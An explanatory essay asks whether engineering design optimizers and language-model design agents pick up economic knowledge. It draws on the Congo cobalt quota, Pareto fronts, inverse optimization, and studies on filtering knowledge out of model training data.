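The Democratic Republic of Congo mines roughly 70% of the world's cobalt, which is used in batteries and jet-engine alloys. In February 2025 its government suspended exports because prices were very low. In October it replaced the ban with quotas of 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027, less than half the country's 2024 output. The price of cobalt rose from around $22 to around $50 a kilogram during 2025.

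Suppose an electric car can use either of two battery packs that store the same energy. One contains 12 kg of cobalt, and the other contains none but is 80 kg heavier. Apart from the cobalt, they cost the same. These figures are illustrative, and real packs differ in more ways. If the carmaker values each kilogram saved at $5, the lighter pack is worth $400 more to it.

| | Cobalt at $22 per kg | Cobalt at $50 per kg |
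|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cobalt | $264 | $600 |
| Value of saving 80 kg | $400 | $400 |
| Better pack | With cobalt | Without cobalt |

The better choice of pack changes when cobalt reaches about $33 per kilogram. An optimizer that minimizes the car's mass will choose the cobalt pack both before and after the export ban, and lose $200 per car at the higher price. Minimizing embodied energy or volume instead wouldn't make it respond to the ban, because neither pack has changed.

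A Pareto front would help if cobalt use were one of its objectives. If the optimizer minimizes total mass and cobalt mass as separate objectives, both packs are on the front, because one is lighter and the other uses less cobalt. The carmaker can then switch packs when the price of cobalt changes, without repeating the search. An optimizer that minimized only total mass would have discarded the cobalt-free pack in 2024, when few people had a reason to want it.

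A designer could also give the optimizer a physical limit, such as an average of 6 kg of cobalt per car. This can work inside one company that knows what is in its warehouse, just as NASA's engineers could work out when water was scarce from its flow through the spacecraft. But Congo's quota has to cover every buyer in the world, and the carmaker can't tell from its own stock whether a jet-engine manufacturer needs the cobalt more.

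## Does an optimizer given only physical objectives stay ignorant of economics?

An optimizer given only physical objectives usually still has some information about economics. The people who set it up decide how much of one quantity is worth giving up for another, and anyone who can see those decisions can work out rough relative prices. But knowing a few ratios is very different from knowing how to buy, sell or bargain, and a program that only does physics can use them only to score designs. Design agents built on language models are different, because they probably learned how markets work before anyone gave them an objective. Researchers have removed knowledge of medicine and biological hazards from small models by filtering their training text, but economics would probably be harder to remove.

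### What counts as economic knowledge

A company that wants to keep economics out of a design program might want to exclude prices, such as $3 for a kilogram of aluminium. It might also want to exclude relative values, which need no currency, such as how many grams of fuel are worth a gram of wing. Or it might want to exclude knowledge of how markets and institutions work, for example that a supplier will often cut its price for a large order, or that buyers look for substitutes after an export ban. A person can understand export bans without knowing any current price, and a program can contain a relative value without information about its origin.

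Economic information can also get in by several routes:

| Where it enters | Example | What someone could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A weight of 0.55 on wing mass and 0.45 on fuel | A relative value |
| Limits | At most 6 kg of cobalt per car | Cobalt is probably scarce or expensive |
| Parts catalogue | 300 steel screws and four titanium ones | Which parts are common, and perhaps cheap |
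| Past designs | Thousands of car bodies, nearly all steel | Roughly what saving a kilogram is worth |
| Training data | News, textbooks and shopping pages | Price figures and how markets work |

Economic assumptions are easiest to see in the objective. The program that designed the box-wing airliner minimized a weighted sum of wing mass and fuel mass, with no dollar amounts, but the costs in that study imply weights of about 0.55 for the wing and 0.45 for fuel. The formula divides wing mass by 100 tonnes and fuel mass by 150 tonnes before applying the weights, so a tonne of wing adds 0.0055 to the score and a tonne of fuel adds 0.003. This implies that an extra kilogram of wing costs the airline about 1.8 times as much as an extra kilogram of fuel.

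Some physical quantities contain prices before anyone gives them a weight, as embodied energy does when analysts calculate it from dollar tables.

Other ratios don't come from a market. NASA's engineers count a kilowatt in a lunar habitat as 70.3 kg, based on the mass of the power equipment. In an optimizer's code, that number looks like a weighting factor derived from an airline's costs, and a reader would need the documentation to tell which one reflected money.

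Limits are harder to interpret. For the aluminium arm in the first section, tightening the sag limit from 1 mm to 0.9 mm would add about 3.6% to the mass, or 17 grams. This is a shadow price, the economists' term for how much the objective would change if a limit moved slightly. If the customer chose 1 mm after seeing how the mass varied, the choice suggests what a stiffer arm is worth to them, but we learn almost nothing about them if they copied the limit from a building code.

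### Reading a price from a choice

Suppose a chip engineer accepts 1 mm² of extra area to save 20 milliwatts, but later rejects a change that would have used 1 mm² to save only 10 milliwatts. She therefore values a square millimetre at between 10 and 20 milliwatts. Further choices can narrow the range without her ever mentioning money.

A single dollar figure then converts the ratio into a price. In the earlier example of an older chip process, enlarging a die from 60 to 100 mm² raised its cost from $9.72 to $17.27, or about 19 cents per square millimetre. At that rate, saving a watt is worth between about $9.40 and $19 to this engineer. A watt drawn continuously for five years uses 44 kilowatt-hours, which cost $4.40 at 10 cents each, so the electricity bill alone can't explain her choices. Perhaps the chip is hard to cool or runs on a battery, but we can't tell which from her choices.

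If we know the whole Pareto front, one choice may be enough. Suppose the best designs for part of a chip follow the curve *P* = 2000/*A*, with power *P* in milliwatts and area *A* in square millimetres. If the engineer minimizes a total cost of *p_A A* + *p_P P*, where *p_A* and *p_P* are the prices of area and power, the total stops falling where

$$\frac{p_A}{p_P} = -\frac{dP}{dA} = \frac{2000}{A^2}$$

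Choosing the 10 mm² design implies that a square millimetre is worth 20 milliwatts, while choosing the 20 mm² design implies a value of 5 milliwatts.

This works only if she was weighing area against power. If her manager had set a firm limit of 10 mm², she would have chosen the same point even if she would gladly have used more area to save power. And if the front has only a few designs on it, a choice gives a range instead of an exact ratio. A carmaker that picks the aluminium beam over the steel and carbon-fibre ones reveals only that it values saving a kilogram at between $1.51 and $28.80.

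### Inverse optimization

The field of inverse optimization studies this kind of inference. Its methods start with a decision and the limits on it, and find prices that would make that decision the best one, whereas an ordinary optimizer starts with prices and limits and finds the best design. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) surveys these methods, which researchers have used to estimate what drivers care about from their routes and what doctors are aiming for from the treatments they choose.

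Suppose a company powers remote weather stations with solar panels and batteries. To get through a run of dull days, twice the number of panels plus the number of batteries must be at least 8. To get through long nights, the number of panels plus twice the number of batteries must be at least 10. The company installs two panels and four batteries. It could have met both requirements with ten panels and no batteries, or with eight batteries and no panels. If a panel costs *p* and a battery costs *q*, and the company chose the cheapest option, then

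$$2p + 4q \le 10p, \qquad 2p + 4q \le 8q$$

The first condition means that a panel costs at least half as much as a battery, and the second means that it costs at most twice as much. If the company's choice at another site with different weather implies that the ratio of panel cost to battery cost is between 1 and 3, the two choices together imply that it is between 1 and 2.

Early methods compared the observed decision with every alternative in this way, which is impractical when there are millions. For linear problems, an analyst can instead find exactly the possible prices by adding positive or zero multiples of the requirements that the design only just meets. At the weather station, the dull-day requirement weights panels and batteries 2 to 1, and the long-night requirement weights them 1 to 2. Any mixture of the two gives a panel-to-battery price ratio between one half and 2, the same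 range as before.

Real decisions rarely fit a single set of prices, so newer methods look for prices that make the decisions as close to optimal as possible. They can minimize the distance between people's choices and the model's, or how much more people's choices cost than the model's at the estimated prices. Some methods can also recover the weights on several objectives at once, such as those an aircraft designer gives to wing mass and fuel, but these problems can be much harder to solve.

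Even with perfect data, the weather stations can reveal only relative prices. The best design is the same whether a panel and a battery cost $100 each or $1,000 each. Prices of zero would fit any data, because every design would then be equally good, so analysts have to rule them out in advance. The problem is worse for inverse reinforcement learning, a related method for long sequences of decisions. Chan and colleagues explain that infinitely many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

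The result also depends on having the right model of how the decision was made. If the company installed four batteries because it happened to have four in its warehouse, the calculation would still produce a price ratio, but a meaningless one. For linear problems, a small change in the data can produce a large change in the estimate.

Information about prices can get into a design program without anyone deliberately doing this calculation. For example, researchers who train a chip placer to imitate experts' layouts want it to learn the experts' trade-offs. If those experts worked for a company where silicon was expensive and power was cheap, the score the placer learns may well reflect those prices.

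### How much do a few ratios give away?

There is a good argument that none of this matters much. Someone acting in an economy needs to know who sells what, how to pay the sellers, what a contract requires, and how to persuade people. Knowing that a square millimetre of silicon is worth 15 milliwatts doesn't help with those things.

Prices also leave out the reasons behind them. In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", Friedrich Hayek pointed out that people who use tin need to know that it has become scarcer, but not whether a mine closed or someone found a new use for it. He considered this a great strength of the price system, since it spares people from having to know everything. It is also reassuring for someone who wants to keep a design program ignorant, because the program could receive an accurate exchange constant for cobalt without learning anything about cobalt mining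 in Congo.

This seems right for a fixed set of ratios, but a series of them reveals somewhat more. If a carmaker updates its cobalt limit every month, and the limit falls from 12 kg per car to 6, a reader who knows that cobalt supplies exist will suspect that something happened to them. An ordinary optimizer has no information about supply, so it only applies the lower limit.

So some systems can infer much more than others from the same ratio, depending on what else they know. A language model that has read about mining in Congo might connect a sudden instruction to avoid cobalt with an export ban. The knowledge behind that connection would have come from its training data, not from the objective.

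### Physics programs and language models

The narrow optimizers in earlier sections never had such knowledge. The 2025 method that produced the airliner with a nearly delta-shaped wing works with wing dimensions and the weights and other quantities that a simulation calculates from them. The simulated annealing program that competed with AlphaChip works with the positions of blocks and a layout score. Running either program longer may improve the design, but it won't give the program any understanding of markets. Any economic information in these programs comes from the weights, limits and data that people gave them.

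Many of the newer design agents, including ORFS-agent (2025), ARES (2026) and the one in PDAGENT-BENCH (2026), use language models. Their objectives are mostly physical, but if a model was trained on much of the public web, its training data probably included text about wafer prices and TSMC's negotiations with its customers. Scoring the model's designs on physical objectives does not remove what it learned from that text.

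This knowledge could affect the designs. A language model asked for the lightest bracket might suggest aluminium rather than beryllium, because nearly all the light brackets in its training data are aluminium. The company might be glad of that, since the choice would reflect some of the cost information that a mass objective leaves out. But it would no longer be clear what the design had been optimized for.

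A developer could test for this by replacing the names of materials with codes and checking whether the agent's choices change. The test would have to disguise the numbers too, because anyone familiar with the properties of metals would recognise "Material 17" as aluminium from its density of 2,700 kg per cubic metre and stiffness of 69 gigapascals.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

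A developer could try to remove economic knowledge from a language model after training, or avoid teaching it. The second approach seems more durable. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Deep Ignorance* on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 550 billion tokens of text.

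Their first filter flagged any document that contained at least two listed terms, such as "pathogen". The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for the final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those that seemed harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

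On one version of a test of hazardous biology, the filtered models did no better than chance, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The filtered models were also hard to retrain. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers. (O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is still not very many, and that an attacker's main difficulty would probably be finding good training text.)

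The filtered models could still answer well when the team put a passage containing the answer before the question. Another technique, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, largely prevented this. But none of the defences worked when the team combined retraining with a supplied passage.

A design agent with no economic training could still read commercial information in the documents it is given. This is a serious weakness, because engineering work is full of such information. A supplier's catalogue lists prices and delivery times, and an email from the purchasing department may explain why last year's alloy is no longer available. The ability to use supplied information also has a benefit. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and let only trusted users connect the model to it. A company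 could do the same with a price list.

Removing whole documents would also be a crude way to take the economics out of engineering texts, because a handbook on casting may give the cost of a mould in the same paragraph as the temperature of the metal. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, developed a finer method that removes individual tokens, and tried to remove medicine from a model's training while keeping biology.

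To find the medical tokens, they used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable topics. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. Labelling all the training data this way would have taken too much computation, so they trained a small classifier on a labelled sample to label the rest. In one version of the experiment, they replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker. In the other, they left the tokens visible but didn't train the model to predict them.

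The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. With the medical tokens blanked out, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed instead, it matched an ordinary model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their answers to common health questions scored about a tenth as high for correctness as an ordinary model's (a caption in the paper gives the figure as up to 20 times worse). Performance in biology fell slightly, but performance in other subjects didn't.

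Filtering became more effective as the models grew, at least up to the sizes in the study. Rathi and Radford warn that this may not continue, because a much larger model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through or look it up with a search tool. When the team deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much weaker. A stricter filter can compensate if the model is large enough, but it makes the model worse at everything else.

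Neither experiment removed economic knowledge or involved a model that designs things, so it is unclear how well the results would carry over. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. The price of a wafer in 2026 is a precise fact, but the idea that people pay more for scarce things is closer to common sense, and a model could pick it up from football transfers, Victorian novels or complaints about rent.

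The vocabulary would also cause trouble, because engineers use "cost" for money but also use "cost function" for any quantity that a program minimizes, including mass. Rathi and Radford's classifier had a similar problem with "virus", which can mean a disease or a computer program, and it used the words on both sides to tell which was meant. That might work for "cost" too. But if removing medicine slightly damages biology, removing economics could damage engineering, the one subject a design agent needs, because some passages are about both, such as a paragraph on why car bodies are made of steel.

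### City 50337

Even a perfect filter might leave enough indirect evidence for a model to work out what is missing. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. In one experiment, they gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then trained GPT-3.5 further on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between a coded city and a known one. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the coded city, so that none gave away the answer.

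Afterwards the model named the coded city 56% of the time, although the question contained no distances and the researchers didn't let it reason step by step. It also did fairly well at picking a typical food from the city's country when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

Past designs could reveal relative prices, much as distances between cities can reveal their positions. Each choice of panels and batteries narrows down the price of one relative to the other. A model trained on thousands of finished designs, with every dollar figure removed, might learn these price ratios without anyone setting up an inverse optimization problem.

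In 2024 this ability was unreliable. The models often failed to identify more complicated mathematical functions from examples, and they did poorly in a test where the hidden information had no name attached. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to do this in situations that mattered for safety, which would require much more complex reasoning. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, so the ability may improve with scale. Rathi and Radford cite this work in discussing their two versions of token filtering. If the medical words stay visible, a model may learn something about them from context even if it isn't trained to predict them, and blanking them out prevents that.

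GPT-3.5 could name Paris partly because its earlier training had covered where Paris is. A model trained without economics would have no such background to draw on. It might infer from enough finished brackets that a minute of welding is worth about 170 grams of aluminium, and still not connect that number with wages.
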